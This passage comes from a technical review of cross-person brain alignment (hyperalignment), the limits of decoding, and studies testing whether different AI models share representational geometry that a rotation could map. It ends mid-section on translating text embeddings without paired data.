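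They then matched clusters of one person's encoded responses to clusters of another's, using only the similarities within each person's data, and fit Procrustes rotations to the matches. They also rescaled each person's data, so the complete map is less constrained than a rotation. A decoder trained on one person and applied to another retrieved the right photograph 69.1% of the time, compared with 97.2% when it was trained and tested on the same person. In a version that used only visual areas, accuracy across people was 62.4% with the alignment and 0.6% without it.

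The encoders were essential. When the researchers tried to align compressed brain data directly, the correct match among 1,000 photographs ranked 429th on average, close to the 500th expected from guessing. With the encoders, it ranked between 7th and 8th. Nakamura and colleagues had needed descriptions of the films to overcome the same problem, but the cleaning here uses only repeated showings. The method removes the need for shared pictures, but it requires a lot of scanning. Each of the four people completed 40 sessions, and the method can't yet be used with someone who has only an hour available.

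*Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues, 2026) also builds a common space without shared photographs, using a vision network's description of each photograph. They report better alignment than with a shared response model or Procrustes rotations. The comparison favours their method in one respect, because it learned from thousands of unshared photographs per person, while the older methods could use only the 872 that everyone had seen.

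Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, is much cheaper than fMRI. In *CHORUS*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on nine people and tested them on a tenth, who had looked at 200 new pictures. Without adapting to the tenth person's data, the decoder picked the right picture 28.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The researchers then adapted it using that person's 200 responses, without labels showing which response went with which picture. Aligning the responses directly to a vision network's description of the pictures gave 67.5% accuracy. Aligning them first to the average response expected from the other nine people, and then to the pictures, gave 78.4%.

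A simple model explains why the detour helps. Write the encoded response of person *p* to picture *i* as

hₚᵢ = vᵢ + δᵢ + eₚᵢ,

where vᵢ is the network's description of the picture, δᵢ is a deviation from it that everyone shares, and eₚᵢ is particular to the person, with an average squared length of η². The expected squared distance from a new person's response is then

- η² + ‖δᵢ‖² to the picture's description,
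- 2η² to one other person's response,
- η² + η²/n to the average response of *n* other people.

With nine people the last figure is 1.11η². The average is therefore closer than any single person, and closer than the picture whenever the shared deviation is larger than a ninth of η². The measured similarities followed this order, with 0.72 for the group average, 0.62 for the best single person and 0.59 for the pictures. This supports hyperalignment's original practice of rotating people to a group average rather than to one another.

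The work also bears on how flexible a map should be. Zuo and colleagues fitted maps from a new person to the group average on half of the test pictures and tried to identify the other half. A shift and a rotation raised accuracy from 53.7% to 89.4%, and more flexible maps did worse.

However, the 78.4% comes from a favourable setting. The program knew the 200 candidate pictures, assumed while fitting that each response belonged to a different one, and used the test responses themselves to fit the map. When the researchers fitted the map on 100 pictures and froze it, accuracy on the other 100 was 75.1%, compared with 86.0% after refitting it on the new responses. The signals were also averages over repeated showings. With a consumer-grade EEG headset and 20 people, accuracy among 200 pictures was only 20.2%, about 2 percentage points higher than with direct alignment.

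The group average still helps when the new person's responses are labelled. With between 10 and 200 labelled responses, going through the group average was 4 to 7 points more accurate than going straight to the pictures. The gain almost disappeared in reconstruction. A program that chose which of two pictures matched a reconstruction was correct 72.0% of the time with the group average and 71.3% without it.

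### Predicting where a person's face areas are

Researchers can also use a common space to predict how a new person's brain is organised. To find someone's face-selective areas, they normally run a localiser, a separate scan in which the person looks at faces and at other things. Subtracting the responses to other things from the responses to faces gives a map with one number per voxel, and the highest numbers mark the face areas.

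Such a map has the same form as a brain pattern, so a rotation can translate it. In the worked example with two brains and a quarter turn, brain 1 responded to a face with (2, 0) and to a house with (0, 1), which gives a face-minus-house map of (2, −1). Applying the reverse rotation gives

(2, −1)Rᵀ = (1, 2).

This equals the difference between brain 2's own responses, (0, 2) − (−1, 0). The prediction needs brain 1's localiser and the rotation, but no face test on brain 2.

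The new person is scanned while watching a film, and other people supply both film scans and localisers. *Cross-movie prediction of individualized functional topography* (Jiahui, Feilong and colleagues, 2023) showed that the new person can even watch a different film from the others, because connectivity hyperalignment doesn't need shared scenes. One film scan can then replace many localisers, provided that other people have already done them.

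The same approach works for maps of meaning, which show how each spot on the cortex responds to different kinds of words or scenes. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* predicted these maps for people scanned during three runs of the nature documentary *Life*. Maps transferred from other people by anatomical alignment were blurred. Hyperalignment restored much of the detail, and models transferred this way predicted new responses better than models fitted to the person's own data. In *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, Tang and Huth pursue the same goal for language, using many hours of data from the reference participants and the new participant's responses to a small set of stimuli.

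Moussa and Toneva (2026) aim to predict brain responses to speech in people they have no recordings from, then improve the predictions with a little data from each person. They note that responses are consistent across listeners in the early auditory cortex but differ sharply in higher language areas. Predictions made without a person's data should therefore work best in the early auditory cortex, and adding that person's recordings should help most in the areas that deal with meaning.

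## What the common space does not show

A common space helps researchers decode one person's brain activity using data from other people. It doesn't show what the shared dimensions mean, or whether the brain uses the information that a classifier can extract from them.

### Axes without labels

Hyperalignment determines how people's data line up with one another, but it leaves the direction of the shared axes open. If Q is any rotation, applying it to everyone's aligned data leaves the fit exactly as good as before:

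Σᵢ ‖BᵢRᵢQ − MQ‖² = Σᵢ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖².

In the earlier example with two brains and a quarter turn, both brains ended up responding to a face with (2, 0) and to a house with (0, 1), so the first axis could be called "face" and the second "house". Turning both sets of responses by a further 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41) for the face and (−0.71, 0.71) for the house. The brains still match perfectly and the two pictures are still 2.24 apart, but the names no longer fit, because the first axis now separates faces from houses and the second responds to both.

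Haxby and colleagues chose their axes by running PCA on the responses to the film, and another film could produce other axes. They write that the dimensions have meaning together, but that the meaning of any one is "less clear". To interpret single axes, they checked how each responded to the still pictures. The first and the fifth both responded more to faces than to objects. But the first was positive only for human faces and negative for all six animal species, while the fifth was positive for human faces, animal faces and all the animals. Someone who had tested only human faces and objects might have given both axes the same name.

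Researchers can also start with a label and look for a direction that fits it. Haxby and colleagues computed the direction that separates the average response to faces from the average response to houses, chairs and shoes. The voxels with positive weights on this direction closely matched each person's face-selective area. The common space therefore contains this distinction, although none of the main PCA axes corresponds to it.

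*Hyperalignment* reports how much of the variance in responses to the film such directions explain.

| Direction in the common space | Share of variance in film responses |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 22% |
| Faces versus objects | 7% |
| Primates versus insects | 6% |
| All 35 dimensions together | 58% |

The overview concludes that the well-studied contrasts play a relatively minor role in responses to natural scenes. The comparison with the first component is a little unfair, since PCA picks that component to have the largest possible variance. The 35 dimensions each explain about 1.7% of the variance on average, and the face direction explains about four times that, but most of the response that people share still has no familiar name.

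The share of variance that a contrast explains also depends on what people are looking at. The contrast between primates and insects explains more than half of the variance in responses to still pictures of animals and objects, but only 6% of the variance in responses to the film. It points in nearly the same direction as the contrast between faces and objects, and responses along the two directions correlate at 0.83 during the film. We cannot tell from the match between brains whether that direction reflects faces, animals or something that goes along with both.

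### What people do not share

If one of 21 people responds to a scene in a way nobody else does, averaging across the group shrinks that response to a twenty-first of its size. A classifier trained on the other 20 people does not reflect it at all. The shared response model will usually drop it, as it would a concept found only in an AI model.

A rotation does not delete anything, so researchers can still study the private response in the person's own aligned data, as a difference from the group average. In *Reliable individual differences in fine-grained cortical functional architecture*, Feilong, Nastase and colleagues (2018) tested whether such differences are more than noise. They used *Raiders of the Lost Ark* again, with 20 new viewers, and aligned the new viewers' data to a common space built from 11 earlier viewers. The alignment used only the first half of the film.

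They then split the second half into two parts. In each part, for each small patch of cortex, they correlated the responses of every pair of people to make a table of how similar each pair was. If people really differ, a patch's two tables should agree. The average correlation between the two tables was 0.540 with anatomical alignment and 0.693 with hyperalignment, and it rose in 82% of the patches. After hyperalignment, the differences between people were smaller but more reliable.

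Nearly all of the improvement was in fine detail. When Feilong and colleagues used only the average response of each patch, reliability rose only slightly, from 0.496 to 0.528. When they subtracted that average and used the remaining pattern, reliability rose from 0.415 to 0.660.

They explain why misaligned data make poor measurements of individuals. The same anatomical spot might respond to faces in one person and to cars in another. The two people will look alike at that spot if a film always shows faces and cars together, but very different if it alternates between them. The result therefore depends more on how the film was edited than on the people. Comparing spots with the same function removes this problem.

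In *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, Feilong, Guntupalli and Haxby (2021) tested whether these finer differences relate to general intelligence. They used data from 876 people in the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. Each person had taken ten cognitive tests, and the researchers scored general intelligence as the factor common to all ten.

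They divided the cortex into 360 regions and tried to predict the score from each region's connectivity. The coarse version of the data had 360 numbers per region, one for its average connection to each region. The fine version had about 10 million, one for every pairing of a spot in the region with a spot anywhere in the cortex, after subtracting the coarse averages. The researchers trained a model on all but one family, predicted that family's scores, and repeated this for every family. The table gives the share of variance in the scores that the models explained, averaged over the regions.

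| Connectivity used for the prediction | Scans during tasks | Scans at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse averages | 14.9% | 8.1% |
| Fine detail without hyperalignment | 17.6% | 11.1% |
| Fine detail with hyperalignment | 27.3% | 19.8% |

With the task scans, hyperaligned fine detail gave the best prediction in all 360 regions. The best region explained 38.9% of the variance, a correlation of 0.62 between predicted and measured scores.

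The researchers rotated each region separately and did not allow any rescaling. The alignment therefore could not bring in information from neighbouring regions or remove noise, so the gain must come from making people easier to compare. One weakness is that the researchers built the common space partly from scans of the people being tested, though they did not use those people's scores. The result also concerns only prediction, and does not show that a particular pattern of connections makes anyone more intelligent.

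Both studies remove differences in the layout of people's cortexes before comparing them, but those differences are real and partly inherited. Gruskin, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity*, analysed Human Connectome Project scans of 178 people watching film clips, including 51 pairs of identical twins and 34 pairs of fraternal twins. They estimated heritability, the share of the variation between people due to genetic differences. Hyperalignment lowered the heritability of responses to the clips by 31% to 33% when it matched people's responses, and by 25% to 30% when it matched their connections.

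This is probably because twins have similar layouts to begin with, so alignment increases the similarity between unrelated people more than between twins. Heritability was low even before alignment, at about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 for regional averages, so the reductions are large only in relative terms. They still show that the aligned data lack some information that distinguishes one family from another. Researchers who want to study that information have to look at the rotations.

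### Information the brain may not use

A linear classifier will use any difference between two sets of patterns, whether or not anything in the brain responds to that difference. So a classifier that can tell from a region's activity whether someone is looking at a face or a house doesn't show that the region represents the difference, or that the rest of the brain relies on it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the inference from decoding to representation the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false.

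Decoding accuracy can be a poor guide to what a brain region represents. In one fMRI study, classifiers decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from the first visual area but only 65% from area V5, even though V5 is the region specialised for motion.

Linking the decoded information to behaviour gives better evidence that the brain uses it. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to tell shapes apart. The shape's category could be decoded from early visual areas whether or not people answered correctly, but from a later region, the lateral occipital cortex, only when they answered correctly. This suggests that people's answers depended on the later region, but a correlation with behaviour can also arise if a region merely carries a copy of the information that people use.

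Intervening in the brain is a more direct test. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (2021), Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues trained mice to turn a wheel to choose whichever of two striped patterns had the higher contrast, and to keep the wheel still if there was no pattern. In most of the cortex they imaged, the researchers could decode whether the mouse was about to move. The signal was strongest in the primary motor area and the area for touch.

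They then silenced 52 sites, one at a time, by shining a laser on mice whose inhibitory neurons respond to light. Silencing the motor and touch areas did not change how often the mice moved, even when they nearly tripled the laser's power. Silencing the motor area only made the wheel turn more slowly, by about 21% at its peak. But silencing visual or frontal areas made the mice behave as if the pattern on the opposite side were not there.

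The size of that effect closely followed how well the researchers could decode the pattern from each site. So decoding was a good guide to the role of visual information but a poor one to that of the movement signal, and the decoding results alone could not have revealed this difference.

Zatka-Haas and colleagues point out that other areas may have compensated for the silenced one, or that the movement signal may be spread so widely that silencing one site does too little damage. Their experiment therefore shows only that no single motor site was necessary for the decision to move, not that the signal has no use. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* cites several experiments with similar results, in which silencing areas with strong decision-related activity did not necessarily affect decisions.

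Silencing a brain region shows whether it is necessary, and stimulating it tests whether its activity can drive behaviour, as *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* explains. In one experiment it describes, monkeys sorted sounds into categories. Stimulating cells in one auditory area shifted the monkeys' judgments towards the frequency those cells respond to most strongly, while stimulating a neighbouring area did not.

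Aligning more brains does not replace such experiments. If activity in one region of every brain only reflects a decision made elsewhere in the brain, that activity will still line up well across people, and a classifier trained on some of them will find it in the others. Neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their own brain activity, is one way to intervene in humans. *Hyperalignment* mentions a study that used other people's aligned data to set the target pattern for participants who had never seen the stimulus. Training people to produce a pattern and then measuring changes in their behaviour could test whether the pattern affects behaviour, which decoding alone cannot do.

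### Codes finer than a voxel

Each voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and different patterns of activity can have the same average. Suppose two people see the same two faces, and a voxel in each brain contains two equal groups of neurons. In the first person, the groups fire at rates of 10 and 0 for one face, and 0 and 10 for the other. In the second person, both groups fire at 5 for either face. The average is 5 in every case, so the two people's voxels match exactly, although only the first person's neurons distinguish the faces.

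Ritchie and colleagues describe a comparison of fMRI with single-neuron recordings in the face-selective areas of macaques. The direction a face was pointing was decodable with both methods. In the areas furthest forward, single neurons also strongly represented whose face it was, but fMRI classifiers could not detect this. Failing to decode something from a scan is therefore weak evidence that the region does not represent it.

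Fine codes may still affect voxel responses, since classifiers can decode orientation despite the narrow columns mentioned earlier. But Ritchie and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about where that signal comes from. Voxels may happen to sample the columns unevenly, or the classifiers may be using a broad bias across the visual map or responses to the edges of the stimulus. In the last two cases, successful decoding would reveal little about the columns.

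In 2011, Haxby and colleagues wrote that the relationship between the tuning of neurons and the dimensions of the common space was unknown. They proposed recording the responses of both neurons and voxels, preferably in the same animals, and fitting a map between the two spaces. Until someone does this for a given region, a match between people's voxels does not show how similarly their neurons are tuned.

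### Whether geometry is what brains preserve

*Hyperalignment* gives a reason not to worry too much about single axes or single neurons. It proposes that brains share the geometry of responses across a whole population of neurons, and that individual neurons develop whatever tuning supports this geometry. Their tuning can then differ between people, much as sentences in two languages can use different words and mean the same thing. The overview relates this to degeneracy, a common property of living things in which structurally different parts perform the same function. It adds that a neuron's tuning may drift over time while the population still carries the same information.

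The success of rotations supports this view, because rotations work well only between spaces with similar geometry. The overview reports that methods that mostly preserve geometry tend to work better on new data. But the same group found that relaxing the restriction slightly improved classification, so a pure rotation is only an approximation.

Part of the argument is true by definition, since a rotation always preserves information if information means the distances between patterns. Whether two people have the same distances is an empirical question. The correlation of 0.32 between people's local geometries after alignment does not answer it, because noise alone could explain why the correlation is below 1.

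The 2018 study by Feilong and colleagues suggests that noise is only part of the explanation. They also applied their reliability test to representational geometry, tabulating how closely each pair of people's geometries matched in each of the two parts of the film. The two tables correlated at 0.472 with anatomical alignment and 0.601 with hyperalignment, so some differences between people's geometries persist from one part of the film to the next. These differences may not all reflect what people's brains represent, since someone who was drowsy throughout would look unlike everyone else in both parts. Still, the evidence fits a broadly shared geometry with stable personal variations better than one geometry that all brains preserve.

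The proposal handles some of the limits better than others. If the information lies in the distances between patterns, an arbitrary choice of axes loses none of it. But the distances do not identify what each pattern represents, so someone still has to know which stimulus produced which pattern. A shared geometry also does not show that the brain uses every distinction in it.

Voxels also remain a problem, because the geometry of averages can differ from the geometry of the neurons being averaged. In the example with two groups of neurons, the two faces are 14.1 units apart in the first person's neurons and 0 apart in the voxel. Haxby and colleagues cite studies that found a relation between the responses of neurons in monkeys and fMRI patterns in humans, so the two geometries are probably not independent. A stricter test would compare two systems in which researchers can record every unit,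 which is routine in artificial networks but not yet possible in a human brain.

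## Whether AI models share a structure that can be mapped

Artificial networks allow a stricter test of shared geometry than brains do, because researchers can present unlimited inputs and retrain the same network from a new starting point. If two networks arrange their inputs in the same way, a rotation can translate between them, and a concept direction found in one should work in the other. If the arrangements match less closely, the map must be more flexible than a rotation or it will work only for some concepts.

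### The shared response model on artificial networks

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, applied the shared response model to networks as if they were people in a scanner. For each of two collections of small photographs, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, they trained ten simple image classifiers and ten copies of a deeper one, ResNet18, making 40 networks in all. They recorded the networks' activations for new images, fitted the shared response model on some of those images and tested it on the rest.

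In the last layer of the simple networks, the shared response explained 91% of the variance for CIFAR10 and 89% for CIFAR100. Comparing the networks unit by unit without alignment showed no meaningful structure. The fit was worse in early layers and in ResNet18, and Lu and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more freedom to learn different representations.

They also proved that a perfect fit is equivalent to identical geometry. Write A and B for the activations of two networks, with one column per image, so that AᵀA and BᵀB hold the similarities between images. If these two tables are equal, then, barring exact ties between stretch factors, the singular value decompositions share everything except the first turn:

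A = U₁ΣVᵀ and B = U₂ΣVᵀ.

Both networks are then rotations of the same shared response, S = ΣVᵀ.

Lu and colleagues think networks differ by a rotation because the output layer can undo it. If the last layer's activations rotate, the output weights can rotate with them, and the network gives the same answers. But output weights can undo a stretch just as easily, so this doesn't explain why networks would differ only by a rotation.

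The way two models are trained may determine whether they are rotations of each other, with the same distances between points. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a linear autoencoder, which uses only weighted sums. With plain gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights in small steps, none of the 48 pairs of runs had matching distances, however much data they were trained on. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs matched reliably once each run had at least 4,096 examples. Starting from small weights had the same effect. Results in larger image networks matched these predictions only in part, so two models trained with weight decay may still not be rotations of each other.

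### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The networks in those experiments shared a design and a task. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that even networks with different designs, training data and purposes represent the world more and more alike as they improve, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

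Their most striking evidence compares vision models with language models. The two kinds of model take different inputs, so pictures and their captions serve as the paired data. The original test used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and a measure based on nearest neighbours. For each picture, the researchers list the ten other pictures whose activations in the vision model are most similar. For its caption, they list the ten other captions that are most similar in the language model. The score is the share of items that appear in both lists, averaged over all the pairs:

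s = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k,

where Nᴬ(i) and Nᴮ(i) are the two lists for item *i*, *n* is the number of pairs and *k* is the length of the lists.

Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. This is about 14 times the chance level, but fewer than two of every ten neighbours are the same. The hypothesis relies more on the trend for more capable language models to score higher.

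The measure depends only on which items are closest, not on how close they are. Huh and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which does depend on distances, and found only a weak trend. CKA makes a table of similarities between all the inputs for each model, after subtracting the average activation, and measures how nearly proportional the two tables are:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖).

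The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. A score of 1 means the two geometries are the same apart from their overall size, so a rotation and a single rescaling would translate one model into the other.

### Correcting the scores for model size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that larger models can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common.

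Part of the problem is the width of the models, the number of units in a layer. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the CKA expected when every picture is paired with a random caption:

√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1),

where P_A and P_B are the numbers of directions over which the two models effectively spread their activations. If both numbers are 512 and there are 1,024 inputs, the expected score is 512/1,023, or 0.50, although the pairing is meaningless.

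Model depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they usually compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the highest score that arises by chance tends to be higher for the deeper models.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by calibration. They shuffle the captions, repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this many times. They then find the threshold *c* that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is

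(s − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if *s* is below the threshold. They applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model and measured how strongly each score rose with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

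Procrustes distance is the measure most relevant to hyperalignment because it is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation. Its trend weakened as much as CKA's, but the trend in shared neighbours survived. A version of CKA restricted to nearby items also showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seemed to match in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart those items are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

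### Finer distinctions

In April, Koepke and colleagues questioned the evidence from neighbours as well. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption about a different car of the same make, so the two models can have different neighbours even when both are sensible.

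Enlarging the collection to 15 million pairs lowered the ten-neighbour score between vision and language models from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections of at least a million pairs. When the list of neighbours grew with the collection, so that it always held 1% of the items, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

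On a set of labelled photographs, fuller captions improved the agreement between vision and language models only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. At that length, the correlation between a vision model's distance table and a language model's was 51% to 58% as high as the correlation between two vision models' tables. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (November 2026) points to a related difficulty. A language model's response to one caption reflects both the scene and the particular wording, so a low score may come from the model's sensitivity to wording rather than from a difference in how it represents the world.

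Shi and colleagues attribute part of the fall in the neighbour score to the test itself, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among millions of items than among a thousand. But enlarging the collection does not affect all models equally. When they went from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the score for language models that differed only in their random starting point hardly changed.

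### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that use them. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues separated the effect of being local or global from the effect of using distances in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. Their global measure without distances was based on the minimum spanning tree, which links the two closest items, then the next closest pair that would join two separate groups, and so on until everything is connected. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

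After calibration, this score was above chance for all 204 pairings and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on global relationships too. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, these links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared, so the tree mostly repeats the local result. Models shared the remaining links more often than chance in nearly all pairings, but the tests did not establish a trend with model size.

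You and colleagues then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the models. If the lengths are *a* and *b*, each divided by a typical distance in its model, the credit is

exp(−|ln(a/b)| / τ),

and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table compares the credit for a link that is 10% longer in one model with the share of the original scores that remained.

| τ | Credit for a 10% difference | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
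|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.007% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global scores fell together, and the stricter the test, the less they rose with model size. Requiring equal distances therefore weakens the evidence for convergence much more than moving from local to global relationships does. But the strictest settings are a poor guide to whether a map would be useful. At τ = 0.01, a link loses 63% of its credit if its length differs by just 1%, and a rotation could tolerate errors of that size. The scores at τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 are roughly what differences of 10% to 17% would produce. However, distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be similar anyway, so some of this agreement is weak evidence of shared structure.

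In October, Shi and colleagues reopened the argument about global agreement. Calibration subtracts a threshold from the real score, then divides by one minus the threshold. The threshold is based on the highest chance result from any pair of layers, which may not be the pair that gave the real score. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.40 and the threshold is 0.10. The calibrated score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. A larger model's best layer scores 0.45, but another of its layers spreads its activations over many more directions and raises the threshold to 0.30. Its calibrated score is 0.15/0.70, or 0.21, so the larger model looks less aligned.

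Researchers measured how consistently CKA rose with model size in four families of language models, on a scale from −1 (it always fell) to 1 (it always rose).

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or weakened sharply in the three families where the threshold grew at least as fast as the score. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family.

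This leaves open whether models converge globally. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The researchers predicted that calibrating every pair of layers before taking the highest score would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed. For BLOOMZ's middle layers, normalising the activations differently changed the trends in both CKA and shared neighbours from clearly positive to strongly negative.

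### What a rotation needs

As with brains, a rotation can translate accurately between two models only if the distances between concepts already match in both. Shared neighbours are not enough, as an invented example with four words shows.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| cats | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| house | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| houses | (5, 1) | (6, 0) |

In both models, each word's nearest neighbour is its own singular or plural, so the neighbour score is a perfect 1. The first three words already match, so a rotation fitted to them moves nothing. Model A's "houses" stays at (5, 1), 1 unit from model B's "house" and 1.41 from its "houses", so a classifier would label the plural as a singular. Model A has one plural direction for both nouns, while model B has a different one for each, and no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

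If the full Platonic hypothesis holds, researchers could use a modest set of paired inputs to determine a rotation between two models, and the same rotation would map concept directions from one to the other. If only neighbourhoods agree, overseers could still tell which known examples a new input resembles, but they could not rely on a translated direction. Agreement on spanning trees adds information about how groups connect, but it does not guarantee that directions will translate either. If Shi and colleagues are right that calibration can hide a global trend, a rotation might work better than the February results suggest, but researchers would still have to test it on held-out inputs.

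The mismatch between vision and language models also seems too irregular for a simple correction. Shi and colleagues looked for a curve that would convert one model's squared distances into the other's. The best rising curve of any shape typically explained only 0.04% to 0.12% of the discrepancy beyond what a straight line explained.

Mapping is more promising between models of the same kind, which is the case that matters when overseers want to carry a concept from one language model to the next. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families ordered the distances between captions within a category similarly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also cite Gupta and colleagues (2026), who used a rotation to translate between independently trained models that each handle both images and text.

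Agreement between models would not by itself show that they have converged on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence also fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Explaining what a representation is about requires saying what the system uses it for, which similarity scores don't measure.

### Dimensions that recur across vision models

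An overall similarity score does not show what models have in common. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke the representations of 162 vision models into parts and checked which parts recur across models.

They gave every model the same 22,248 photographs of everyday objects and recorded the activations in the layer before the output. For each model, they made a table S of similarities between all the photographs, with values from 0 to 1. They then looked for a smaller table W, with one row per photograph and 50 columns, such that

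S ≈ WWᵀ, with no negative entries in W.

Each column of W is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph expresses it. If a dog has the values (0.8, 0.1) on two dimensions, a cat (0.7, 0.1) and a pizza (0, 0.9), the predicted similarity is 0.57 between the dog and the cat and 0.09 between the dog and the pizza. Requiring the entries to be non-negative helps to fix the axes, which hyperalignment leaves arbitrary. Rotating W would leave the predicted similarities, WWᵀ, unchanged but would usually make some entries of W negative.

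The researchers paired each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model and measured how similar each pair was. They then averaged each dimension's similarity over the other models and corrected for chance to get its universality score. A score of 0 means the dimension recurs no more than chance predicts, and 1 means it recurs perfectly.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at only 0.84, so the best dimensions reached about 64% of what was possible. The scores form a continuum, with no natural cutoff for counting a dimension as shared. 80% of models had at least one dimension in the top quarter and one in the bottom quarter.

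People who looked at the photographs with the highest values on each dimension found no clear pattern in only 4% of the most universal dimensions, compared with 78% of the least universal. Most of the universal dimensions concerned kinds of object, such as animals or food, rather than colour or texture. No single choice of architecture, objective or training data explained which models had more universal dimensions, and neither did size or accuracy.

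Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects (the correlation across models was 0.74). They were better, too, at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (a correlation of 0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted people's choices slightly but consistently better than the less universal half (42% correct versus 37%, where guessing would give 33%).

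Mahner and colleagues suggest that models and brains share these dimensions because the same visual world shapes both. They acknowledge that people built the models for tasks people care about and that the photographs show everyday objects, so some of the agreement may reflect those choices. The dimensions found in only one model matter as much to that model's geometry as the universal ones, so a map that kept only the shared dimensions would discard much of what each model represents.

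### Features that several models share

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to match models part by part. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) contrasts this approach with alignment by rotation, which assumes that models hold the same structure apart from a shift, a rescaling and a rotation. Sparse methods assume that each input involves only a few of many underlying concepts, an assumption the paper describes as more realistic.

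Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained sparse autoencoders on a range of models and found that the resulting features often agreed more across vision and language than the raw activations did. They describe an activation as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise.

Z is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the input X has, and it is the same for all models. M gives the strength of each attribute, and A contains the direction for each. Both M and A vary between models. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

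This would explain why models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. Two inputs that share many attributes will be close together in any good model, but how close depends on the strengths, which differ between models. If the directions in A differed between models but kept the same angles to one another, a rotation could correct for the difference. It could not correct for different strengths in M.

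Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text embedding models agree better on common words than on rare ones. The disagreement shrinks roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, as expected if the cause is too few examples. A map between models is therefore likely to be least reliable for concepts that rarely appear in the training text. Subtracting each model's average activation and scaling all activations to the same length consistently improved agreement.

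Matching thousands of features after training is laborious. Mahner and colleagues mention an alternative by Thasarathan and colleagues, who trained a single sparse autoencoder on several vision models at once to find one set of directions for all of them. The shared response model is similar in that it fits the common part and each participant's own layout at the same time.

### Translating embeddings without paired texts

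All the comparisons so far use paired inputs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to do without them in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. A text embedding model turns a passage into one list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate between two models' embeddings using a million passages for each model, with no passage in common.

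Small networks convert each model's embeddings into a shared space and back out into either model's format. Training imposes several conditions on them:

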